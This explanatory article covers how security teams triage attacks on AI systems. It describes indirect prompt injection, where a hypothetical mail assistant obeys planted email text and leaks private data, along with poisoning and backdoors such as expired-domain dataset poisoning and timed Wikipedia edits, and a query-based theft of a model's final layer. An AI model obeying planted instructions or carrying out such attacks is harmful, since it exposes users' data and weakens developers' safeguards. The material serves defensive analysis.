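# How security researchers decide which AI attacks matter in practice

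## What security triage is, and the kinds of attack on AI it sorts

Security triage is the sorting of reported attacks by how urgently they need a response, including deciding that some need none. Software companies have done it for decades, and AI developers have adopted much of their vocabulary. The research literature on attacks is too large for anyone to work through attack by attack, let alone a team with a few engineers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counted more than 11,354 references on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

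Reports of ordinary software flaws, which often go to the same teams, have multiplied too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counts 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, as Greig (2026) reported in *Google*, for the news site The Record. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) puts the year's total above 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice that of 2025, and says that AI systems now find flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. These counts cover all software, so they measure the load on triage teams but not how dangerous attacks on AI are.

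Assessing a security report takes hours to days, according to Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl. He adds that better reports take longer to assess, while the fix itself is usually quick. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes two waves of reports. At first people sent him machine-written reports of crashes that had never happened, and in February 2026 he stopped paying for reports. Then the quality recovered, but the volume stayed high. Many of the new reports described real bugs that didn't affect security, and people running the same tools sent in duplicates. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) concludes from his years leading security for the Go programming language that the bottleneck has moved from finding possible flaws to working out which ones are real. He suspects that attackers have the same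 bottleneck. In *Needle problem?*, Ellis (2026) argues that the weak point is the design of the report queues. Companies built them never to miss a true report, which was practical only while sending one took effort.

### From a flaw to an attack in use

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a set of conditions that lets someone break a security policy, stated or implied. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public catalogue that gives each known software vulnerability an identifier. An exploit is the input, code or procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A proof of concept is a working demonstration, typically by a researcher on a test system. Exploitation in the wild means attackers have used the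 vulnerability against real targets.

One case from 2026 went through all of these stages in days. An autonomous research agent from Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust software, which was catalogued as CVE-2026-1731. Greig reports that Google's analysts saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of public disclosure, and five more within seven days. Most flaws are never exploited. The same analysts counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August, compared with more than ten thousand disclosures in August alone. The true number could be higher because some exploitation goes unnoticed, but even several times 141 would be a small share of the vulnerabilities disclosed. A triage team therefore has to find a small minority of reports, and the BeyondTrust case suggests that it may have less than a week to do so.

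Usually, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the vendor and delays publication while the vendor investigates. The vendor tries to reproduce the problem, decides whether it is a vulnerability, and prepares a fix or declines to. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program assign identifiers to vulnerabilities. The assigning organisation is very often the vendor itself, because the rules give the first opportunity to whoever has the most appropriate scope. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses to assign an identifier, or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body within the programme must make its own determination. If that body finds a vulnerability, it must direct another organisation to assign the identifier. The process is harder for a researcher whose finding is still private, who has to open a formal dispute if the vendor decides that no vulnerability exists.

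The non-profit MITRE is the assigner of last resort, handling flaws that no other assigner covers. A submitter must identify what the flaw affects, categorise it, and state a good-faith belief that it is unique and valid. MITRE then checks, as far as is practical, for reasonable evidence that the flaw exists. An entry in the catalogue therefore shows that a flaw passed this modest check, but not that it matters in practice.

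Staff at NIST's National Vulnerability Database used to add severity scores and lists of affected products afterwards, and aimed to analyse every entry. The Hacker News (2026) reported that submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that since 15 April 2026 the staff by default add details only to entries that meet set criteria, such as those in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference that day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*. NIST is now doing triage at national scale, which leaves each vendor and user with more of the sorting to do.

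Attacks on AI fit this process unevenly. The CVE Program forbids assigners from basing a decision only on the type of technology, so a vendor cannot reject a report merely because the product is an AI model. But the rules also advise against counting a bypass of an inherently imperfect detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Many of the defenses around AI models rely on imperfect detection of this sort, so there is often room to argue about whether a given report describes a vulnerability.

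### The main kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, to make a model misclassify it. Vassilev and colleagues cite stop signs that a vision model labeled as speed-limit signs. Anyone who can alter the input can carry out the attack, and it harms people who rely on the model's output, such as the passengers of a self-driving car.

In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do something its developer forbids, such as giving instructions it would normally refuse to give. The attacker is the customer, so any harm falls on the developer or on anyone the user targets with the output.

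In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content, such as a web page, shared document or email, that an AI system reads while working for someone else. It works because generative models take in instructions and data through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart. The victim is often the user, who has done nothing wrong and may see nothing unusual. An injection can be worded much like a jailbreak, so the two are easy to confuse in a report, though they put different people at risk.

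In a poisoning attack, the attacker controls some of a model's training data or tampers with its parameters directly, harming anyone who later depends on the model. Poisoning can leave a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. In the NIST glossary's example, a square of white pixels makes an image model return whatever label the attacker chose. To use this kind of backdoor, the attacker must be able to influence the training data and later put the trigger into an input.

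In two further kinds of attack, the attacker seeks information. In model extraction, an attacker recovers details of a model's architecture or parameters, often by sending it many queries, which harms the company that owns the model. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. This harms the person the record describes, and the harm can be serious even if the record's contents stay hidden. For example, if a model was trained on the files of patients with a certain disease, an attacker who learns that someone's file was among them also learns that person's diagnosis.

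### Threat models, and the system around the model

Analysts can learn little about an attack's urgency from the name of its type. To judge urgency, they write a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard form in machine learning research, which has four parts.

The goal is the damage the attacker wants to cause, such as a wrong output, a service that stops working, or a leak of private data. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the training data, the features the model uses and its algorithm. White-box access means full knowledge of a model's internals, black-box access means only being able to send inputs and see outputs, and gray-box access is anything in between. Capabilities are what the attacker can do, such as send queries, alter training data,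 or control a document that the model will later read. Strategy is how the attacker uses knowledge and capabilities to reach the goal. An attacker with white-box access can calculate which small change to an image will mislead the model most, while one who can only alter training data might plant a backdoor.

Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers often assume white-box access because it tests a system against the worst case. They call black-box attacks the most practical, since these need only the interface that any customer uses. Surviving a white-box attacker is strong evidence that a defence works, but an attack that needs white-box access is much weaker evidence of risk to a product whose internals are secret. The same attack may be entirely realistic against a model that anyone can download.

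Apruzzese and colleagues object that all four parts of the standard form describe the attacker's relation to the model, although the model is only one component of a deployed product. Other software prepares the input before the model receives it, and further software, or a person, may act on the output. Some inputs never reach a model. In many network intrusion detectors, for example, traffic that matches a known signature takes a separate path that uses no machine learning. The attacker may also be unable to see the model's output. Someone posting spam on a social network may not learn whether a model flagged the post, or may learn it late and indirectly, which undermines any method that depends on trying an input, reading the result and adjusting.

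The surrounding system can also make an attack more dangerous. A chatbot that only talks can at worst produce bad text. When the same model is connected to tools, it becomes an agent, a program that takes actions on someone's behalf, and an attacker who misleads it may be able to run code or extract data. A proof of concept against the model alone can therefore overstate or understate the danger to a product, and the triage team can't tell which without looking at the product.

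Security engineers draw a system's parts and mark where data crosses from less trusted to more trusted zones. *AI Threats*, a textbook chapter from No Starch Press, has such a diagram for a model that customers reach over the web. The user's browser is a low-trust zone, the interface that checks requests is medium-trust, and the databases and model behind it are high-trust, meaning engineers can reasonably assume that the data there is accurate. That assumption fails for an assistant that reads email, because strangers write some of its data.

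### A running example: the mail assistant

Suppose a company offers an assistant that can summarise a user's email, answer questions about it and send replies. An attacker sends the user an email containing text meant for the assistant, perhaps placed where a human reader would not see it. When the user later asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant reads the attacker's text and treats it as an instruction. It gathers private details from other messages and sends them to an address the attacker controls.

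Vassilev and colleagues list an attack in which a model in an email client forwards messages to an attacker's inbox, and a variant in which the model sends the malicious message on to all the user's contacts. They also cite demonstrations in which the model requests a web address that belongs to the attacker and includes the stolen data in the request.

In threat-model terms, the attacker's goal is to leak private data. The attacker needs to know little beyond the user's email address, and must guess that an assistant reads the mail. The only capability required is getting a message into the inbox, and the strategy is how to word the text and where to place it. For the attack to succeed, the assistant must open the message, follow the planted text instead of the user's request, have access to something worth stealing, and have a way to send it out. A report that demonstrates only the second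 of these conditions shows that the model can be manipulated, but does not yet show a leak.

Triage puts five questions to such a report.

- Who could do this? Here, anyone who can send the user an email. An attack that required a colleague's account, or a hand in the model's training, would have far fewer possible authors.
- With what access? Black-box access will do. If the assistant is on public sale, the attacker can buy a copy and rehearse on it before writing to anyone.
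- How reliably? Researchers usually answer with an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals judged to have been reached under a stated number of attempts. The judge, meaning whoever or whatever decides that an attempt succeeded, may be a person, a rule or another model. A low rate is less comforting than it looks when another attempt costs one more email.
- With what harm? That depends on what is in the mailbox and on what the assistant may do unasked. Identical text could expose a confidential contract in one product and merely spoil a summary in another.
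- For how long? An attack has persistence if its effect outlasts the session in which it was made. Should the assistant keep a memory between sessions and store the attacker's instruction there, deleting the message would not end the attack.

Companies turn the answers into a decision with severity scores or a bug bar. The best-known scoring system is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. A bug bar is a published table that lists the severity of each kind of flaw. The answers describe the product as it stands, and engineers can change some of them without touching the model. Vassilev and colleagues point out that current defences against injection are incomplete and that designers may do better to assume some attempts will succeed. If the mail assistant needed the user's approval before sending anything to a new address, and could not fetch web addresses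 on its own, the planted text might fool the model as often as before, but the attacker would have a much harder time getting the data out.

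## What surveys of practitioners and reviews of papers say about assumed attackers

Researchers who publish an attack have to make assumptions about the attacker's access, usually without knowing how companies run their models. Researchers test these assumptions by surveying the people who build and protect AI systems about what they fear and what an outsider can access, and by reviewing the literature to count the assumptions made in published papers.

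### What practitioners fear and what they know

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, all from Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each one, they spoke to a developer of machine learning models and whoever was responsible for security, and asked which of eleven attacks would affect the organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing (also called model extraction), and only two chose adversarial examples. The published votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so the exact counts are slightly unreliable.

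Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning ranked first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post abuse. One financial technology company named Tay when explaining its choice. If so, a famous incident influenced respondents more than any estimate of who could reach their organisations' training data. Few respondents were equipped to make such an estimate. Five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer had no suitable tools for securing their models. One security analyst, who worried mainly about targeted phishing and malware, said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Most of the organisations were in security-sensitive fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity, so companies in general may have been even less prepared.

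In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork with an advertisement that did not mention security. Nearly half had never heard of attacks on machine learning, and only one had put any defence in place. One participant thought an attacker would have to break into the company's back end to use adversarial examples, but the company offered its models through a public interface, which is all a black-box attacker needs.

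Many participants did not know who was responsible for protecting the models. Some had no time for it, and some who built financial models would not accept any loss of accuracy, because it would cost their clients money. A participant who worked on military intelligence was the exception, and reported seeing such attacks "all the time". Mink and colleagues chose their sample for variety and did not try to measure how common each obstacle is. Still, many of the people interviewed had never assessed the risk, so the low priority practitioners give these attacks does not necessarily reflect an expert judgement that the risk is small.

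### Six attacks compared with real access

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that mainly covered third-party access to AI models and their training data. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked with AI models answered all or part of an anonymous questionnaire. They reported whether a third party could reach the training data, send inputs to the model, see its outputs or obtain the model itself. The researchers then compared the answers with published overviews of six kinds of attack.

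Outsiders tended to have either the ability to send queries and see the results (32.8% of respondents) or no access of any kind (25.1%). Another 7.4% of respondents let outsiders send inputs but not see the outputs. Grosse and colleagues calculated these percentages from all 271 people, but a quarter of them left at least one of these questions blank, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Respondents who gave outsiders this access | What papers assumed too generously |
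|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% directly, more through public sources | Control of 10–30% of the data |
| Backdoor | Training data, and later an input with the trigger | 4.7% | Control of 10–30% of the data |
| Adversarial examples | Inputs, and for white-box attacks the model too | 34.6% black-box, 4.1% white-box | Full knowledge of the model, or hundreds of queries |
| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% | Thousands of queries |
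| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% | Free choice of the inputs |
| Attribute inference | The model's parameters | 4.8% | Access to the parameters |

For poisoning, the assumption that outsiders can influence training data is more realistic than the 6.6% suggests. Among respondents who kept their final training data closed, more than half used some public data, and 10% took more than three quarters of their data from public sources. An attacker could tamper with that material before the company collected it. The less realistic assumption was how much data an attacker could alter, which was at least a tenth in 16 of 17 poisoning papers. Even if a company takes 30% of its data from the web, any one attacker would control only some of the websites it comes from, so the real mismatch is probably larger than the survey figures imply.

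Backdoor papers made similar assumptions, with 20 of 32 altering 10–30% of the data. However, almost half of the respondents (48.1%) took a model from someone else and trained it further on their own data. An attacker who supplies such a model can plant the backdoor beforehand, without needing the company's data. Twelve of the 32 papers studied this situation, and because it is common in practice, more could reasonably have done so.

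For adversarial examples, the black-box assumption matched the circumstances of about a third of respondents, and the white-box assumption matched those of very few. The attacks in eight of eleven black-box papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set their limit in that range. Most of those who allowed queries permitted either fewer than 100 or an unlimited number.

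Grosse and colleagues treat the rarity of this middle range as a mismatch, which is only partly fair, since an attack that needs 500 queries also works where there is no limit. Summing their figures gives about 24% of respondents who allowed at least 1,000 queries. A further 20% or so allowed some queries but fewer than 1,000, and most of these allowed fewer than 100. An attack that needs only a few dozen queries could therefore reach up to 44% of respondents' systems, compared with 24% for one that needs 1,000. That is a real gain for the attacker, but an attack that needs 1,000 queries would still threaten many systems.

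Model stealing had the largest gap between the queries that attacks needed and the queries that practitioners allowed. Of 40 papers, 26 described attacks that needed more than 1,000 queries, and ten of those needed more than 100,000, which only about 17% of respondents allowed. Roughly another tenth of respondents let outsiders see outputs without choosing the inputs, which researchers had hardly studied. A few had made their model public, so attackers had no need to steal it.

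Membership inference suited tight query limits better, because most methods need only one query per record. An attacker with fewer than 100 queries could still find out whether a particular patient was in a hospital's data, but could not check a whole population. These methods assume that the attacker can submit the record to the model, and that assumption fails where the attacker sees only outputs. Attribute inference, in which an attacker works out a general property of the training data, was the least realistic of the privacy attacks, because researchers usually assumed access to the model's parameters. Few respondents gave outsiders that access, and some of those who did had also published the training data.

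Each of the six attacks was possible against at least one respondent, so the survey gives no reason to dismiss any of them outright. Grosse and colleagues found no significant correlation between respondents' knowledge of security and the access that outsiders had. They suggest that the business model or type of application may explain that access better. A triage team therefore has to check a product's actual settings to know whether it is exposed, even when the people running it know security well.

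The percentages are rough. Grosse and colleagues estimated a margin of error of around 6%, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and they recruited through personal contacts, social media and online communities. About three quarters of the respondents' companies had their headquarters in Europe or North America.

### Language models and agents

The questionnaire was not meant for people who only used tools such as ChatGPT, and it closed in July 2023. Its figures mostly describe companies running their own models, often on fairly small inputs. Products built on language models can be much more open. A public chatbot accepts queries from anyone who signs up, and the mail assistant in the running example takes input from anyone who knows the user's address. Applying the 25.1% with no outside access to such products would be a mistake.

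More recent studies touch on language models but mostly address different questions. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. This agrees with the interviews by Mink and colleagues, but 12 people is a very small sample for six statistical tests. After a standard correction for multiple testing, only one of the six results would remain significant, and it concerns a background in privacy, not security.

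*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with staff of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for intrusions. The interviewers presented five risks specific to language models because they expected that security experts might not have them in mind. One was model drift, a gradual loss of performance that involves no attacker. This method can show how experts react to a risk once they hear of it, but not whether they would have worried about it otherwise. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) reports how seven developers at one company judged three threat modelling methods, including whether each had turned up threats they would have missed.

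Two other studies describe who bears the security risk. Some of the fifteen industry participants interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) could not assure their clients that their AI systems were secure, because their own vendors had given them no such assurance. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), which draws on authorised attempts to break into AI agents, describes developers who rely on vague instructions to the model for security, or leave it to users who cannot fully judge the risk. A survey of such developers could easily record a defence when they have only instructed the model to be careful.

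Researchers can also underestimate what attackers can do to language models. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) covers white-box attackers and black-box attackers who can read refusals, adjust their prompts and test attacks on other models, as any customer of a public chatbot can. But its threat model excludes attackers who train the model further or write the opening words of its answer. These exclusions are unrealistic for open-weight models, whose parameters are public, because anyone who downloads one can do both.

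### What respondents cannot know

None of the participants interviewed by Mink and colleagues monitored their models for attacks. Some tracked accuracy, which might reveal large-scale poisoning but would probably miss a few adversarial examples, and some tracked nothing. If people in this position report no attacks, it means only that they noticed none. Grosse and colleagues asked for ratings of how detectable attacks would be, on a scale from 1 to 100, but the answers centred on 50 and carried so little information that the researchers left them out of the analysis.

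Survey answers about access have the same weakness, since respondents can only describe the routes they know about. Three quarters of the people Grosse and colleagues surveyed said that outsiders could not obtain their model. Apruzzese and colleagues report that Sun and others examined mobile apps directly in 2021 and found that 41% of those using machine learning did not protect their models at all. These figures cover different products, so they do not contradict each other. But unlike a questionnaire, inspection can reveal an exposed model that its owner believes is safe.

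Surveys of practitioners cannot establish whether attacks are common or rare. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) claims that attacks on machine learning systems are significantly more frequent than many practitioners realize. That may well be true, and if so, a low count from a survey is unreliable, but evidence of the actual frequency has to come from logs, investigations and incident records.

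### What published papers assume

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against those attacks, from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 72% were mainly about attacks and 52% considered evasion, in which inputs called adversarial examples make a finished model give the wrong answer. The organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed mostly had other worries, and adversarial examples got only two votes.

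The papers covered a narrow range of technology. Some 89% considered only deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and 63% ran their tests on images. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, where models face attackers every day. One in five experimented on a real machine learning system. More than a quarter (27%) did not mention economics, and Apruzzese and colleagues add that papers which did measure cost often left out human time and expertise. They stress that each individual paper may be sound. As a group, however, the papers are a poor guide to the overall danger, because they contain little about many of the systems that companies defend.

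The review also found that papers label attackers' access inconsistently. One paper's "white-box" attacker knew the training data, while another's did not. A third paper described almost the same attacker as the second but called it "gray-box". One paper said in a single sentence that its attacker had no access to the target model and had access to its public interface. A triage team that filters reports by these labels would sort identical attacks differently, so it needs to read what each attacker could see and change.

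A newer paper, *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026), classified the papers cited in 16 overviews of AI security and privacy and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. Among those from security venues, 189 were on attacks and 90 on defences, so about two thirds were on attacks, close to the 72% in the earlier review. Papers from AI venues were nearly balanced, with 332 on attacks and 297 on defences. Leading general machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML leaned slightly towards defence, while computer vision conferences leaned heavily towards attack.

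The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which overviews were included. One overview of black-box attacks cited 172 attack papers and five defence papers, while another, on defences with mathematical guarantees, cited 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. The first overview alone could explain why attack papers outnumber defence papers by 126 overall. Zhang acknowledges that the method measures how overviews represent the field rather than everything the field produces. The figures for security venues are more convincing because two separate counts, made in different ways, roughly agree. Neither count includes defences that companies build but never publish.

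*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) compares research topics with reported harm. It categorizes 359 papers from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024, and 320 incidents involving AI vendors from a public database. Model extraction and inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data, made up a quarter of the papers. Model theft and adversarial examples accounted for less than 10% of the incidents, while toxic content and false or misleading information made up 47%. This is weak evidence that researchers study the wrong attacks. The database includes harms that involved no attacker, and it depends on reports from journalists, users and researchers, who may never notice that a model has been copied but can easily see a chatbot's offensive answer.

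### Should researchers assume the strongest attacker?

Those who favour worst-case assumptions argue first that secrecy fails. Cryptographers design systems to stay secure even when the enemy knows everything except the key, and many researchers hold machine learning to the same standard. Companies publish models, employees leak them, and attackers build imitations to practise on. Limited access may not hinder the attacker much either. Apruzzese and colleagues cite work by Song and Mittal, who found that the accuracy gap between white-box and black-box attacks is much smaller than previously estimated.

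The history of defences supports this side too. Mink and colleagues describe how early defences stopped the attacks known at the time but later failed against attackers who took the defence into account. If their designers had tested them against a well-informed attacker from the start, fewer people would have trusted them.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue instead that researchers should begin with what an attack costs the attacker and what it brings in, and use these to estimate how likely it is. Likelihood and potential damage together determine the risk, and a defence is worth building only if the risk justifies its price. In 2022 Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, applied this reasoning to adversarial examples in an exchange on Twitter. He wrote that computing the altered input is cheap, but building a tool that produces varied attacks without recognisable marks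 is expensive. More common attacks were already getting past detectors, so he asked, "why prioritize this one?" Gilmer and others had tried to relate research on adversarial examples to real-world conditions as early as 2018, though mostly for computer vision.

Worst-case assumptions also raise the standard for defences. Zhang points out that an attack paper succeeds by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and against attackers who adapt, without making the product worse. In federated learning, for example, participants train a shared model by sending in updates instead of their data, and an attacker using gradient inversion tries to reconstruct the data from an update. The attack often works best when the update comes from a single training example, but a defence must be shown to work in broader and more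 realistic settings. By this standard, a defence that would stop most real attackers can look like a failure because someone once defeated it in a laboratory.

The best argument for assuming a worst-case attacker is that today's limits on access are often just settings. Grosse and colleagues found that access is usually restricted, but they warn against relying on this in a security assessment because a company can change its query limit at any time. Attackers now use simple methods partly because these still work, but better defences or cheaper tools could lead them to use more sophisticated ones.

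Critics of worst-case assumptions can answer that a company has to assign its engineers now, and can revise its priorities when an attack becomes cheaper. Apruzzese and colleagues still consider it appropriate for researchers to study attackers with perfect knowledge, and object mainly when an assessment leaves out the cost and likelihood of an attack. The two sides therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. A worst-case attacker is the right test for a defence that has to last, but it doesn't help an engineer much in deciding which report to open first.

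The remaining dispute is over where research effort should go, and the answer probably differs by field. Zhang accepts that researchers must find out how a new kind of system fails before they can defend it, and that attack studies sometimes show a threat to be weaker than people believed. But in areas such as adversarial examples and membership inference, where researchers have studied attacks for years, Zhang expects another attack paper to be worth less than a better defence.

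A paper can assume a weak attacker and still be unrealistic. Apruzzese and colleagues caution against studies in which the attacker has almost no access and compensates with a very elaborate method, because a real attacker would look for an easier route to the same goal. They prefer work that varies the attacker's power. Barradas and others did this for FlowLens, a system that analyses network traffic. They began with attackers who did not know FlowLens existed, and when these failed, they gave the attackers more knowledge and capability. When results are reported this way, including the failures, a triage team can see how much access an attack needs and compare that with the access its own product allows.

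## How much access, money and skill attacks need

Unlike the FlowLens study, some papers test only one kind of attacker, so a triage team has to work out for itself how demanding the attack is. The table below is ordered from the most access to the least. More people can usually carry out an attack that needs only the access in a lower row.

| Access the attacker needs | What it allows | Who typically has it |
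|---|---|---|
| The model's weights (its parameters) | Calculating the most damaging input, and rehearsing in private | Anyone, for an open-weight model; otherwise insiders and thieves |
| Unlimited queries that return scores | Measuring how each small change shifts the model's confidence | Customers of services that report probabilities |
| Unlimited queries that return only answers | Trying inputs until one works | Users of a free translator or chatbot |
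| A few queries | Testing a handful of carefully chosen inputs | Users who face a fee or a query limit |
| One message, with no visible reply | Guessing what will work and sending it | Anyone who can write to a user of the mail assistant |

Apruzzese and colleagues call systems like those in the last row "invisible". One example is Facebook's spam defences, which have four layers that look for automation, fake or stolen accounts, unusual activity and forbidden content. A spammer whose post disappears cannot tell which layer caught it, and the same post may get a different response next time. An attack that sends thousands of queries quickly would probably fail before any reached a content model, because the automation layer would detect the traffic.

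Attackers can pay to regain some of this lost visibility. For example, the operators of a phishing page can subscribe to the security product that detects such pages, load their own page and see whether the product blocks it, although this is slow.

A substitute model can also make up for missing access. The attacker trains or downloads a model that does the same job as the target, uses full access to it to calculate an adversarial example, then sends only that example to the target. Models that learn the same task from similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so an input that fools one may fool the other, which researchers call transfer. Transfer can turn an attack that needs the target's weights into one that needs a single message, although the attacker can't be sure the input will work on the target. An attacker who trains the substitute on the target's answers must also query the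 target many times first.

A triage team should check whether an attacker could get a good substitute for the model before dismissing a white-box attack because the company keeps its weights secret. If the mail assistant runs on a lightly modified open-weight model, an attacker can download something very close to it.

### Poisoning on a small budget

Poisoning attacks require access to training data. Two studies suggest that attackers may need access to far less of this data than assumed in the papers Grosse and colleagues reviewed, and that this access can be cheap.

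*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calculates the price of placing material in ten popular image datasets. The maintainers publish lists of web addresses with captions or labels, and users download the images themselves. Some of the addresses are on domains whose registration has lapsed, and anyone who buys one of these domains controls what later users download from it. For less than $60 a year at 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset. In LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, that would be roughly 40,000 images.

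The researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They answered requests only with error messages, so nobody received a poisoned image. To test the attack, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The domains hosting those images would have cost $1,000 altogether. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture in 60% of cases, and it made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsuitable in more than 90% of cases.

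Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, a common source of training text. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but many developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia produces on the 1st and 20th of each month. The snapshot process copies articles in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article just before its turn can get text into the snapshot even if an editor soon deletes it from the live site. The researchers could usually predict an article's turn to within about half an hour, and estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would reach the English snapshot. They made no edits to check this, and they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker below that rate.

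These experiments showed that outsiders could cheaply gain access to training data, but not that anyone had used that access. A search of two of the image datasets for domains that had changed hands and then served altered pictures found no malicious case. After the researchers reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets published cryptographic hashes, which reveal whether a file has changed. But checking hashes also rejects images that someone has merely resized. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three newer datasets came out without hashes even after the attack was public.

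Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how much poisoned text an attacker must add to a language model's training data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Researchers had usually expressed this amount as a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so they would be harder to poison if the required percentage were fixed. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, which was meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

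The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (word fragments) out of 260 billion. Controlling 0.1% of the same data would have required 260 million tokens, about 620 times as many.

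When the researchers poisoned the fine-tuning of finished assistants, the number of poisoned examples again mattered most. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data a hundredfold barely weakened it. An attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, perhaps by working for a contractor that supplies it. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that the feasibility of getting this access is less well studied.

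They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training text survives later safety training. The backdoors they planted in that text triggered only simple behaviours, either producing gibberish or switching from English to German. A backdoor that made an agent take a harmful action in one particular situation might need more documents.

Together, the two studies do not show that anyone with $60 can plant a backdoor in a commercial chatbot. The $60 bought images, while the 250 documents were text that the researchers added to their own training data. If 6.5% of malicious edits reached a Wikipedia snapshot, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to place 250 documents, and edits full of gibberish would be easy to notice. Publishing new web pages might be easier, but the pages would have to get past the developer's data filters. Still, a triage team can no longer reject a poisoning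 report by arguing that no outsider could control a meaningful percentage of the data.

### One layer of a commercial model for under $20

Model stealing looked impractical in the survey by Grosse and colleagues because most published attacks needed so many queries. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that a large number of queries can cost little. They recovered the final layer of two commercial OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20.

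The attack relies on a basic fact about how language models are built. To choose the next token, a model first computes a list of *h* internal numbers, written *g(p)* for a prompt *p*. It then multiplies them by a matrix **W**, which is its final layer:

scores = **W** · *g(p)*

The result has one score for every token in the vocabulary, which means tens of thousands of scores or more, while *h* is typically a few thousand. The lists of scores can vary in only *h* independent ways. Once an attacker has collected *h* independent lists from random prompts, every further list is a combination of earlier ones. The point at which this begins reveals *h*, the model's width. When Carlini and colleagues tried the method on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, they got 2,047. A standard calculation on the same lists then gives **W** itself, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

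Commercial services didn't return complete lists of token scores, but some reported probabilities for the most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower any token's score. Carlini and colleagues combined these two features to reconstruct the full list over many queries. They found the width of a newer model, gpt-3.5-turbo, for under $200 and estimated that recovering the whole matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI had given permission, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

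The attack recovered only one layer of a model, so it did not produce a working copy. The methods researchers had used to copy small networks in full do not scale to commercial language models. The immediate damage was that outsiders learned the model's width, which gives a clue to its total size.

OpenAI and Google nevertheless changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had said that someone might extend the method to recover more, and a company can restrict an interface without retraining the model. When a fix is that easy, it can be worth making even if the attack has done little harm so far.

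### Attacks that weakened under realistic conditions

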